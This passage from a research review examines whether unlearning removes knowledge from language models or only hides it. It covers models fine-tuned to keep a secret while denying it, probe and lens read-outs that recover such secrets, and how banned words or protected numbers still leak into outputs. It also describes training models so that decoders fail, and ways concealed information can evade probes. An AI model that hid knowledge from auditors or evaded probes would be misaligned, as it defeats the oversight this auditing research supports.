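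information before = information erased + information in both

information after = information found only afterwards + information in both

If the first total is 0.8 bits, the second is 0.6 and the two models share 0.5, then unlearning has erased 0.3 bits. Goel and colleagues call the shared part residual knowledge and report that it correlates with how vulnerable the model is to attempts to reconstruct the data.

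However, both models read the same text, and the text alone may show which set a question belongs to. If all the questions to be forgotten concern certain authors, a probe could pick them out by the authors' names, even in a model that had never trained on those questions. Some of the shared information may therefore come from the question instead of the model's memory.

Reisizadeh and colleagues tried to recover the actual answers from the hidden states. They trained a small decoder on each layer's hidden states for most of the questions, then tested it on the rest. In one example, three unlearned models gave the wrong year for an event, but the decoder produced the correct year from a late layer of each.

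Three of the five earlier methods reduced the score for repeating news articles verbatim from 56.3 to 0.3 or less, but decoders still recovered a significant amount of the text from several layers. The evidence is less striking for questions about the news, because much of that knowledge had not been suppressed. The unlearned models' ordinary answers scored between 38.7 and 53.4, compared with 63.7 before unlearning.

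The decoder may also supply part of an answer. The 400 TOFU questions concern only 20 authors, so unless the split keeps the authors separate, a decoder can learn about an author from one question and use this to answer another. The main results compare unlearned models with the original, which had seen the material. Running the decoder on a model that had never seen the material would show how much the decoder can achieve without leftover knowledge.

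To remove more of the information, Reisizadeh and colleagues propose PARS (Probe-Adversarial Representation Suppression), which trains decoders to recover the material while training the model to make them fail. After brief further training on a small part of the news material, the PARS model scored 26.8 for verbatim repetition, while earlier methods scored between 39.5 and 78.9, so it resisted relearning better but not completely. Reisizadeh and colleagues also claim perfect forgetting on TOFU in their introduction, but their results table gives the PARS model a leakage score of 13.0, about half the original model's 26.7.

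Other work finds leftover knowledge in the weights. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) reports that supposedly erased knowledge can return when a model trains on unrelated data, because the network tends to restore its original encoding. The paper leaves open whether this applies to the larger models used in practice.

### Models trained to keep a secret

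Researchers can test a read-out more easily when they know what a model is hiding. Cywiński and colleagues trained their first secret-word models on conversations in which the user always guessed wrong, so the model had to infer the word from the hints.

A separate language model that read only the hints found the word for more of these models than the logit lens did. Sparse autoencoder features did worse than the lens, with the word among their top five candidates at least once for 55% of the models. On individual prompts, the separate model was right 54.5% of the time with one guess, while the lens and the autoencoder features were each right 35% of the time with five.

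In a follow-up, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained three kinds of model:

- Secret-word models, based on Gemma 2 9B, gave hints about "gold", "moon" or "flag".
- Models based on Llama 3.3 70B followed an encoded instruction in the prompt, such as a required style, without revealing it.
- User-gender models, also based on Gemma, answered questions as though the user was female or as though the user was male, but denied knowing the user's gender.

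The training data included examples of refusing to reveal the secret, and separate tests confirmed that the models had learned to use the secret. For the word and gender models, the researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat. They had not done this in an earlier draft, where the read-outs worked unrealistically well on the secret word because the narrow training had biased the hidden states towards it. The same problem may have inflated the results for the first 20 models, which were trained only on the game.

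A smaller language model, the auditor, then tried to guess each secret from a question and its answer, with or without a read-out. The table gives success rates in per cent, except for the encoded instruction, which is scored from 0 to 100 by how close the best of five guesses came. Random guessing would get gender right 50% of the time.

| What the auditor received | Word, when asked for hints | Word, when asked directly | Instruction, when asked directly | Gender, when asked directly |
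|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer only | 42.1 | 1.1 | 13.4 | 50.5 |
| Also the logit lens | 84.0 | 4.1 | 21.4 | 66.2 |
| Also the tokens most similar to the hidden state | 85.1 | 2.8 | 52.2 | 57.9 |
| Also descriptions of autoencoder features | 62.4 | 1.4 | 26.3 | 87.0 |
| Best prompting method | – | 7.2 | 96.8 | 97.7 |

The read-outs clearly helped in several cases. The same read-outs from the original Gemma model did not help the auditor find the word or the gender, so the useful signal came from training on the secret. No read-out was best for every secret, and some misled the auditor. On ordinary requests, for example, the logit lens lowered the score for the encoded instruction from 23.7 to 18.5.

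Asking the model for the secret rarely worked. But the best method that used only prompts and the model's text beat every read-out on all three kinds of secret, by a wide margin for the instruction and a narrow one for the word. These experiments show that hidden states can reveal a secret the model denies knowing, but not that reading them is the best way to find it.

The read-outs may have scored low on direct questions about the secret word because a model can learn to refuse such questions without retrieving the word. The word may therefore be absent from the hidden states during many refusals, even though it is still stored in the weights. The model does need the word when someone asks for a hint, which is when the read-outs worked best.

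But part of the failure came from the earlier read-outs, which evidently missed information that was in the hidden states. *Activation Oracles* (2025) trains a language model to answer questions about another model's hidden states. On the secret-word task, this decoder reached 21%, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method.

### When is information removed rather than concealed?

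*SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning, distinguishes methods that try to remove knowledge from those that only try to stop a model from expressing it. It describes complete and irreversible removal as hard to guarantee. A model can stop stating a fact without the knowledge having been removed.

A better test compares the unlearned model with one that never trained on the material:

evidence of leftover knowledge = decoder's accuracy on the unlearned model − accuracy of an equally trained decoder on the model that never saw the material

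Suppose a decoder answers 40% of questions from the unlearned model's hidden states, and an equally trained decoder answers 35% from those of a model that never saw the material. Most of the first decoder's success then comes from guessing or from clues in the questions, and only the 5-point difference suggests leftover knowledge. This comparison is most practical with small models or invented facts. Researchers could also compare how quickly the two models learn the material, since a model that has lost it should learn it no faster than one that never had it.

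Even retraining from scratch removes only the influence of the chosen documents. The new model may learn the same fact from another source or infer it from other facts it learns. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (2026) calls for unlearning some of these supporting facts too. For example, a model that has forgotten who Ben's mother is can still infer it if it knows who his full sister is and who her mother is. Whether a fact that can still be inferred counts as removed depends on whether the aim was to delete a record or to prevent anyone from obtaining the fact.

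Failing to decode a fact doesn't prove that it is absent, because the hidden states may contain it in a form the decoder can't read. They must contain at least the information the decoder used if it succeeds on new examples that don't themselves give away the answer. Suppose two numbers in a hidden state are each +1 or −1, all four combinations are equally common, and the secret is whether the signs match. Neither number alone helps predict the secret, and a linear probe fitted in the usual way gives every combination a probability of 50%, but multiplying the numbers reveals the secret every time. If the two numbers are at different token positions, a read-out that examines one position at a time will also miss the secret.

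Something similar may have happened with RMU, an unlearning method that changes hidden states directly. It had performed well against linear probes on a benchmark of hazardous biological knowledge, but Reisizadeh and colleagues' decoders, which wrote free-form answers, recovered more from models trained with it than the earlier results had suggested.

Decoders can also develop blind spots for specific concepts, as *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes in oracles after fine-tuning. The paper measures the hidden word's probability and rank as well as whether the oracle outputs it, because the correct word can rank highly without being the oracle's answer.

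A decoder's failure to find information is especially weak evidence that the information was removed if the model was trained against that decoder. A model trained with PARS learns to make a certain kind of decoder fail at certain layers, so a failure there may mean only that the information has moved or changed form. Testing for removal requires different decoders, at other layers, that were not used in training.

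## What happens when a model is told not to mention something?

A prompt that bans a word usually contains that word, so it is unsurprising when a read-out finds it somewhere in the network. It is harder to tell whether the ban has any effect beyond that of mentioning the word, and whether the word influences what the model writes.

Researchers often compare such bans with a 1987 psychology study in which Daniel Wegner and colleagues reported that telling people not to think about a white bear can make the thought more prominent. If language models worked the same way, a concept would be easier to detect in the hidden states after a ban than after a request to include it. A weaker claim is that a banned concept is easier to detect than one the prompt never mentions.

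### Probing for 17 banned concepts

Ramnauth and Scassellati tested 17 concepts, including knives, passwords and white bears. They wrote eight prompts for each concept and gave every prompt to Llama 3.1 8B in five versions. The prompt "Describe an arctic environment" appeared on its own or with one of these additions:

- "Include white bear in the description."
- "Do not mention white bear."
- a ban on mentioning or alluding to "a large white mammal living in arctic regions"
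- "Do not mention flowers."

They trained linear probes for each concept at every layer, then applied them to the hidden states from each version of the prompt. The table gives average probe scores, between 0 and 1, at the layer where the scores for the direct ban and the plain prompt differed most.

| Hidden states that the probe read | Plain prompt | Direct ban | Ban by description | Request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
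| The concept's own tokens (layer 4) | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Average of all tokens (layer 1) | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| Last token only (layer 3) | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

After the first few layers, prompts that requested the concept generally scored highest, prompts that banned it scored lower, and the plain prompt scored lowest. When the ban only described the concept, the averages across all of Llama's layers were 0.77 for a request, 0.55 for a ban and 0.14 for the plain prompt. The order was the same for Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore claim that banned concepts persist in the hidden states, but not that a ban makes them more active than a request does.

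Even the claim about persistence is less informative than it sounds, because the average over all tokens includes the banned word. A high score may mostly show that the hidden state at "bear" identifies the word "bear".

Reading only the last token avoids this but makes the result depend on word order. "Do not mention white bear" ends with the concept, while "Include white bear in the description" does not. Early layers often mix in information from neighbouring words, which may be why the ban scored 0.67 at layer 3 and the request only 0.37, about the same as the plain prompt. The ban's lead over the plain prompt shrank in deeper layers.

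The probes still detected the concept when the ban described it without naming it, but a description like "a large white mammal living in arctic regions" leaves little doubt about the animal. The experiment has no prompts that include the name or description without an instruction about it, so it can't separate the effect of banning a concept from the effect of referring to it.

The evidence from late layers is also unclear. In the main text, a descriptive ban has its largest effect on Llama, 0.529, in layer 32, the last layer. In one appendix table, the effect peaks at 0.511 in layer 1, and in another, no late layer has a value above 0.496. The effect is large either way, but we can't tell whether it peaks near the start of the network or at the end.

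Ramnauth and Scassellati also measured attention to the concept's tokens, which was probably about a sixth lower under a ban than under a request. Their text gives averages of 0.001 under a ban and 0.012 under a request, but the 0.001 is probably a misprint. The text gives the difference as −0.002, and the appendix implies an average of about 0.010 under a ban.

Banning the concept did not clearly draw more attention to it than banning something unrelated (0.0104 against 0.0094, p = .55). This comparison used only seven pairs of prompts, so it could easily have missed a real difference.

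Some individual heads differed more. One head in layer 14 gave the concept 0.068 more attention under a ban than under a request, and 0.053 more than under an unrelated ban. The comparison with the unrelated ban had a p-value of 0.0057. Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 heads, so about six would reach that level by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation because the same head stood out in both comparisons, but both used the same measurements under the ban, so they aren't independent.

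### Did the banned concept change the text?

Ramnauth and Scassellati scored how close each output was in meaning to the concept, and counted the outputs that named it.

| Version of the prompt | Average similarity to the concept | Texts that named it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| Request | 0.395 | 48.3% |
| Direct ban | 0.284 | 0% |
| Ban by description | 0.282 | 0% |
| Unrelated ban | 0.299 | 12.3% |

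On matched prompts, text written under a direct ban was 0.012 closer to the concept than text written from the plain prompt. This is a small effect (d = 0.23, or 0.23 standard deviations), and a request for the concept moved the text ten times as far. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the model often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead.

But the texts written under an unrelated ban were closer still. A ban on flowers should not make a model write about white bears, so some of the shift may come from adding any ban at all. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the researchers removed texts that named the concept from the two groups where it was banned but left them in the other groups, where they probably raised the average.

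The removals also make the two zeros in the table uninformative. Each group started with 408 texts, and 33 are missing under the direct ban and 28 under the ban by description. If those texts are missing because they named the concept, the bans failed on 8.1% and 6.9% of texts, not far below the 10.0% for the plain prompt.

Ramnauth and Scassellati did not intervene on any hidden states, so their study can't show that the lingering concept caused the shift in the text. They leave open whether the concept helps the model follow the ban or is merely present while the model follows it.

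### Is the ban responsible, or the naming?

An experiment in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* comes closer to separating the two. Claude models received an instruction about a concept, then copied an unrelated sentence, such as one about a crooked painting. Some instructions told the model to concentrate on the concept, and others said it was irrelevant to the task. The researchers read the hidden states over the copied sentence with the J-lens, which lists the words each state disposes the model to say. They counted a trial as positive if the concept ranked first at any layer and position.

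With no instruction, the concept almost never ranked first. It ranked first on some trials when the model was told to ignore it, and on considerably more when the model was told to concentrate on it. This looks like a mild white bear effect, because telling the model to ignore the concept made it appear more often than giving no instruction did.

Two conditions in an appendix change this interpretation. In one, the prompt named the concept without any instruction about it. The concept reached the top on most trials, nearly as many as when the model was told to concentrate on it. In the other, the prompt told the model not to think about the concept, and the rate was about the same as for a bare mention. When the prompt called the concept irrelevant, the rate was well below that of a bare mention in every model.

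So naming the concept seems to account for most of its trace in the hidden states. The prohibition changed the trace little, while a different phrasing reduced it. These results come from tasks about categories and arithmetic. The pattern was different when the models had to count characters silently, perhaps because that task was harder for them.

Counting trials this way also gives a word that ranks first once the same weight as one that ranks first throughout the sentence. Lindsey (2026) used a finer measure in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Lindsey told Claude models to write a set sentence while thinking, or not thinking, about an unrelated word such as "aquariums", then measured how closely the hidden states along the sentence matched a vector for that word.

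The match was stronger after "think" than after "don't think". Attaching a reward or a bad outcome to thinking about the word had much the same effect as the instructions. The two studies are compatible if naming a word is enough to put it into later hidden states and the instruction then changes how strongly it appears there.

In some models, including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the match fell to its baseline by the last layer. The word then had effectively no influence on the next token, although it was easy to detect in earlier layers.

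Lindsey suggests a simple mechanism, which the study did not test. Some heads may copy earlier words fairly indiscriminately, and an instruction to think about a word may mark the upcoming sentence as a place for those heads to copy more. Models probably learned this because prompts often tell them to talk about a particular topic. The study used only a few prompt templates, and the J-lens results show how much phrasing can matter.

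An instruction may also add a concept's name to the hidden states without adding much else about the concept. Gurnee and colleagues told a model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python. The word "python" rose sharply in the J-lens. But once they removed the part of the hidden state that the lens could read, the output of a probe trained to recognise real Python code barely changed, whereas real Python code changed it a lot. Similarly, finding "knife" in the lens after a model is told not to mention a knife doesn't show that the model is representing a kitchen with a knife in it.

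The lens sometimes shows words that look like a reaction to failing to suppress a thought. The researchers told a model not to think about each of 40 concepts while it copied a sentence, then checked the lens for "damn" and words beginning with "fail". The "fail" words appeared on 93% of trials and "damn" on 82%, but neither appeared when the model was told to think about the concept. In the base model, before training as an assistant, the "fail" words appeared on 17% of trials and "damn" on 30%.

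The banned concept appeared in the lens on nearly every trial, leaving hardly any successes to compare with the failures, so the results don't establish that the trained model noticed its failure. The instruction itself may also bring up these words, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge.

The text that follows a ban may also matter. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) placed distracting text after instructions not to mention something, and found that the banned concept became more accessible immediately after the instruction. Longer distractors strengthened this rebound, while repetition helped the model suppress the concept. In the paper's circuit analysis, early layers suppressed the forbidden tokens and a few heads in the middle layers amplified them. Ramnauth and Scassellati's probes found almost the reverse, detecting the concept most easily in early layers.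 The two results may be compatible, because a layer can contain a lot of information about a word while pushing the output away from it.

### Avoiding a word can depend on representing it

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether a model uses its representation of a concept to avoid naming it. They wrote sentences that imply a concept without naming it, such as "Their trip included croissants, the Louvre, and a ..." The model had to name either the country the sentence described or a different one. The word "France" isn't in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't confuse the effect of naming a concept with the effect of banning it.

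They kept the 63 items on which the model reliably did both tasks. For each item, they removed the lens direction for the implied answer from one of two bands of layers, which began about 38% and 75% of the way through the network.

Removing "France" from the later band made the model less likely to say it in both tasks. Removing it from the earlier band left the model able to name France when it was supposed to, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to name something else. An equally large change along another country's direction had a much smaller effect, so general damage to the model can't explain the result.

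This is good evidence that the model used its earlier representation of France to avoid saying "France". It answers, at least for this task, the question that Ramnauth and Scassellati left open. A banned concept in the hidden states may be part of how the model follows the ban, and erasing the concept could make the model more likely to say the word. But the experiment covers only short answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and a model writing a story has many more chances to reveal a word indirectly.

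### Secret words in stories

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, studied those indirect effects. They gave a model a secret word, such as "violin" or "patience", and asked it to write a short story. A guesser, usually the same model, then saw two of these stories written with different secret words and had to say which one belonged to a given word. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

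The instruction about the word varied by condition. In one condition, the prompt gave the word without mentioning secrecy. In another, the model was told not to reveal the word or hint at it, and in a third, it was told to avoid every theme and image connected with the word.

| Model | No secrecy instruction | "Don't reveal" | "Actively hide" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 97–100% | 79% | 27% |
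| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 78% | 25% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 97–100% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97–100% | 71% | 26% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 42% | 9% |

None of the stories contained the secret word, but when the word was "violin", for example, Sonnet wrote about a character who finds "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant" and draws a bow across its strings.

The column with no secrecy instruction best separates the effect of naming the word from the effect of prohibiting it. The stories reflected the word most clearly when nobody had told the model to hide it. Telling the model to keep the secret reduced the effect by 20 to 27 percentage points in three models and by far more in GPT-5.4, but made no difference in Opus. Naming the word, rather than prohibiting it, therefore seems to have brought it into the stories.

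The last column is harder to interpret because a model can also reveal a word by steering its story away from it, which can push the guesser's score far below 50%. A model told to hide "patience" wrote about a furious man smashing a plate and driving too fast. When the guesser looked for a story about patience, it picked the other story. If a guesser is right only 25% of the time, anyone who knows this can reverse its answers and be right 75% of the time.

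When Sonnet was told to hide a secret word, it set 10 or 11 of its 15 stories in a lighthouse, whatever the word was. But when the word was "lighthouse", it wrote about a hospital waiting room. Nothing in that story points to a lighthouse, but the absence of one is noticeable when the story is compared with the others.

Holtzman and West describe all seven models they tested as leaking, which is too strong for some of them. Their 420 comparisons per model come from only 15 stories. These make 105 pairs, and the guesser judged each pair four times, once for each word in each order. The comparisons are therefore not independent, and the significance tests overstate the certainty of the results. This matters little for scores near 80%, which also held up fairly well with other sets of words. It matters more for GPT-5.4's 42% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's 45%. When other models read GPT-5.4's stories,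 they scored 43% and 50%.

The type of writing also made a big difference. Short jokes revealed nothing about the secret word, partly because models often repeated the same joke. Opus told one about atoms for 11 of the 15 secret words. The word was in the prompt and available to the network while it generated the joke, but it had no visible effect on the text.

Small models showed little or no effect in stories either. One of them was Llama 3.1 8B, the model in which Ramnauth and Scassellati found a small shift in meaning. Their measure may be more sensitive, or the results may differ because the prompts did. Small models may also be poor guessers, in which case their stories could have contained clues they failed to recognise.

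In another condition, the prompt told the model not to mention the secret word and to focus its mind on a decoy word instead. Llama 4's score for the secret word fell from 79% to 51%, while the decoy scored 71%. DeepSeek and Opus showed a weaker shift in the same direction, and Sonnet did not follow the pattern. The prompt banned mentioning either word, but the stories still tended to reflect the one it emphasised.

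Holtzman and West take this as behavioural evidence that the leakage depends on what the model attends to. They note that a guesser named the real word in 12 of 75 trials and the decoy in 9, but never both in the same trial. If the two guesses were independent, we would expect both in only one or two trials, so finding none is weak evidence that one word displaces the other. In the J-lens experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could represent two unrelated concepts at the same token while copying a sentence. Nobody measured attention or hidden states in the story experiments.

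### Protected numbers

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the instruction to keep something secret does seem to affect the output. They put random numbers in the prompts of eight commercial models with instructions never to reveal them, then gave the models harmless tasks, such as listing numbers of the same length. All eight refused when asked for the number directly, but their lists still varied with it, often because the protected number appeared more rarely than expected.

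Fairoze and colleagues measured this avoidance as

suppression = 1 − (rate at which the model writes the protected number) / (rate expected by chance)

Suppose a model writes 10,000 two-digit numbers. By chance, each number from 00 to 99 would appear 100 times on average. If the protected number appears 37 times, suppression is 1 − 37/100 = 0.63. Most models write some numbers more often than others, but this doesn't bias the average suppression when the protected numbers are chosen at random. If a model's lists didn't depend on the protected number, averaging over many such choices would give exactly the chance rate.

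A two-digit number starts with 6.64 bits of uncertainty, and leakage was measured by how much uncertainty remained after a separate program examined the outputs. Across the eight models, those with more suppression also tended to have more leakage, with a rank correlation of 0.95.

That correlation mainly reflects the difference between models that avoid the number and models that barely react to it. Among the models that leaked most, the relationship between suppression and leakage was much less clear. Claude Opus 4.6 had a suppression of 0.63 and left 4.18 bits of uncertainty, while GPT-5.4 had a higher suppression of 0.69 but leaked less, leaving 5.54 bits. Fairoze and colleagues report a correlation of 0.50 among "three leaky models", but three models are too few to show anything, and elsewhere in the paper they put six models in the leaky group.

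Two experiments provide better evidence than the correlation. In one, the prompt contained several numbers of the same length, but the instruction protected only one of them. The outputs revealed the protected number far more often than chance and the others only at chance, so appearing in the prompt was not enough for a number to affect the outputs. This was true for two-digit and four-digit numbers, whether or not the protected number was prominent in the prompt.

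The other experiment varied only the wording of the instruction. For at least some models, demanding secrecy more forcefully made the number easier to infer. With a brief instruction, the program identified 5.4% of Opus's protected digits, no better than the 10% expected from guessing. With a long and emphatic confidentiality policy, it identified 64.3%. GPT-5.4 behaved similarly, but Gemini 3.1 Pro avoided the number almost completely under every wording.

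They also followed OLMo 3 32B, an open model, through successive stages of training. The remaining uncertainty fell from 2.91 bits in the base model to 1.37 bits at the end. Reinforcement learning and training on example answers each increased the leakage, but preference training with DPO made no clear difference. The base model was already far below 6.64 bits, so later training strengthened the dependence on the number but did not create it.

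The results of the story and number experiments seem to conflict on whether the effect comes from naming something or from prohibiting it, but the two tasks gave the models different opportunities to use what was named. A writer can use the word "violin" to choose a setting or a character, so naming it is enough to influence a story. A random number suggests no theme, and a model listing numbers has no reason to include or exclude it until an instruction singles it out. Consistent with this, open-ended prompts revealed almost nothing about the protected numbers, while the secret words showed most clearly in stories.

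### Presence, influence and intent

The probe and lens results mainly show that information is present. Finding a banned word in the hidden states of an unrelated sentence the model wrote later is more informative than finding it in those of the prompt, because some of the information must have moved to the later sentence. But the model can still copy that sentence perfectly, as it did in the J-lens experiments, so the information doesn't necessarily affect the visible text.

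The story and number experiments show that the word or number in the prompt influenced the output, because changing it changed the output. They don't show which hidden states or attention heads carried that influence, since most of the models were available only as commercial services. The experiment with France identifies an internal direction that affected the answer, but only when the model had to name one thing. A stronger test would remove the trace of a banned word from the hidden states while a model writes a story, then check whether the story still reflects the word.

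None of these experiments shows that a model intended to reveal or conceal anything. Intent would require at least that the model represented an effect on a reader and chose its words because of it. A fixed penalty on the protected number's logit could produce the same gap in a list without any representation of a reader. A model that was good at concealing the number would write it as often as any other number, because avoiding it would reveal it.

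Researchers could test this by telling the model that a missing number would reveal the secret, or that nobody will read the list. If its behaviour changed, they could look for a representation of the reader and remove it to see whether the change disappeared. Even a positive result could have a simpler explanation, such as a learned response to the words in the new instructions.
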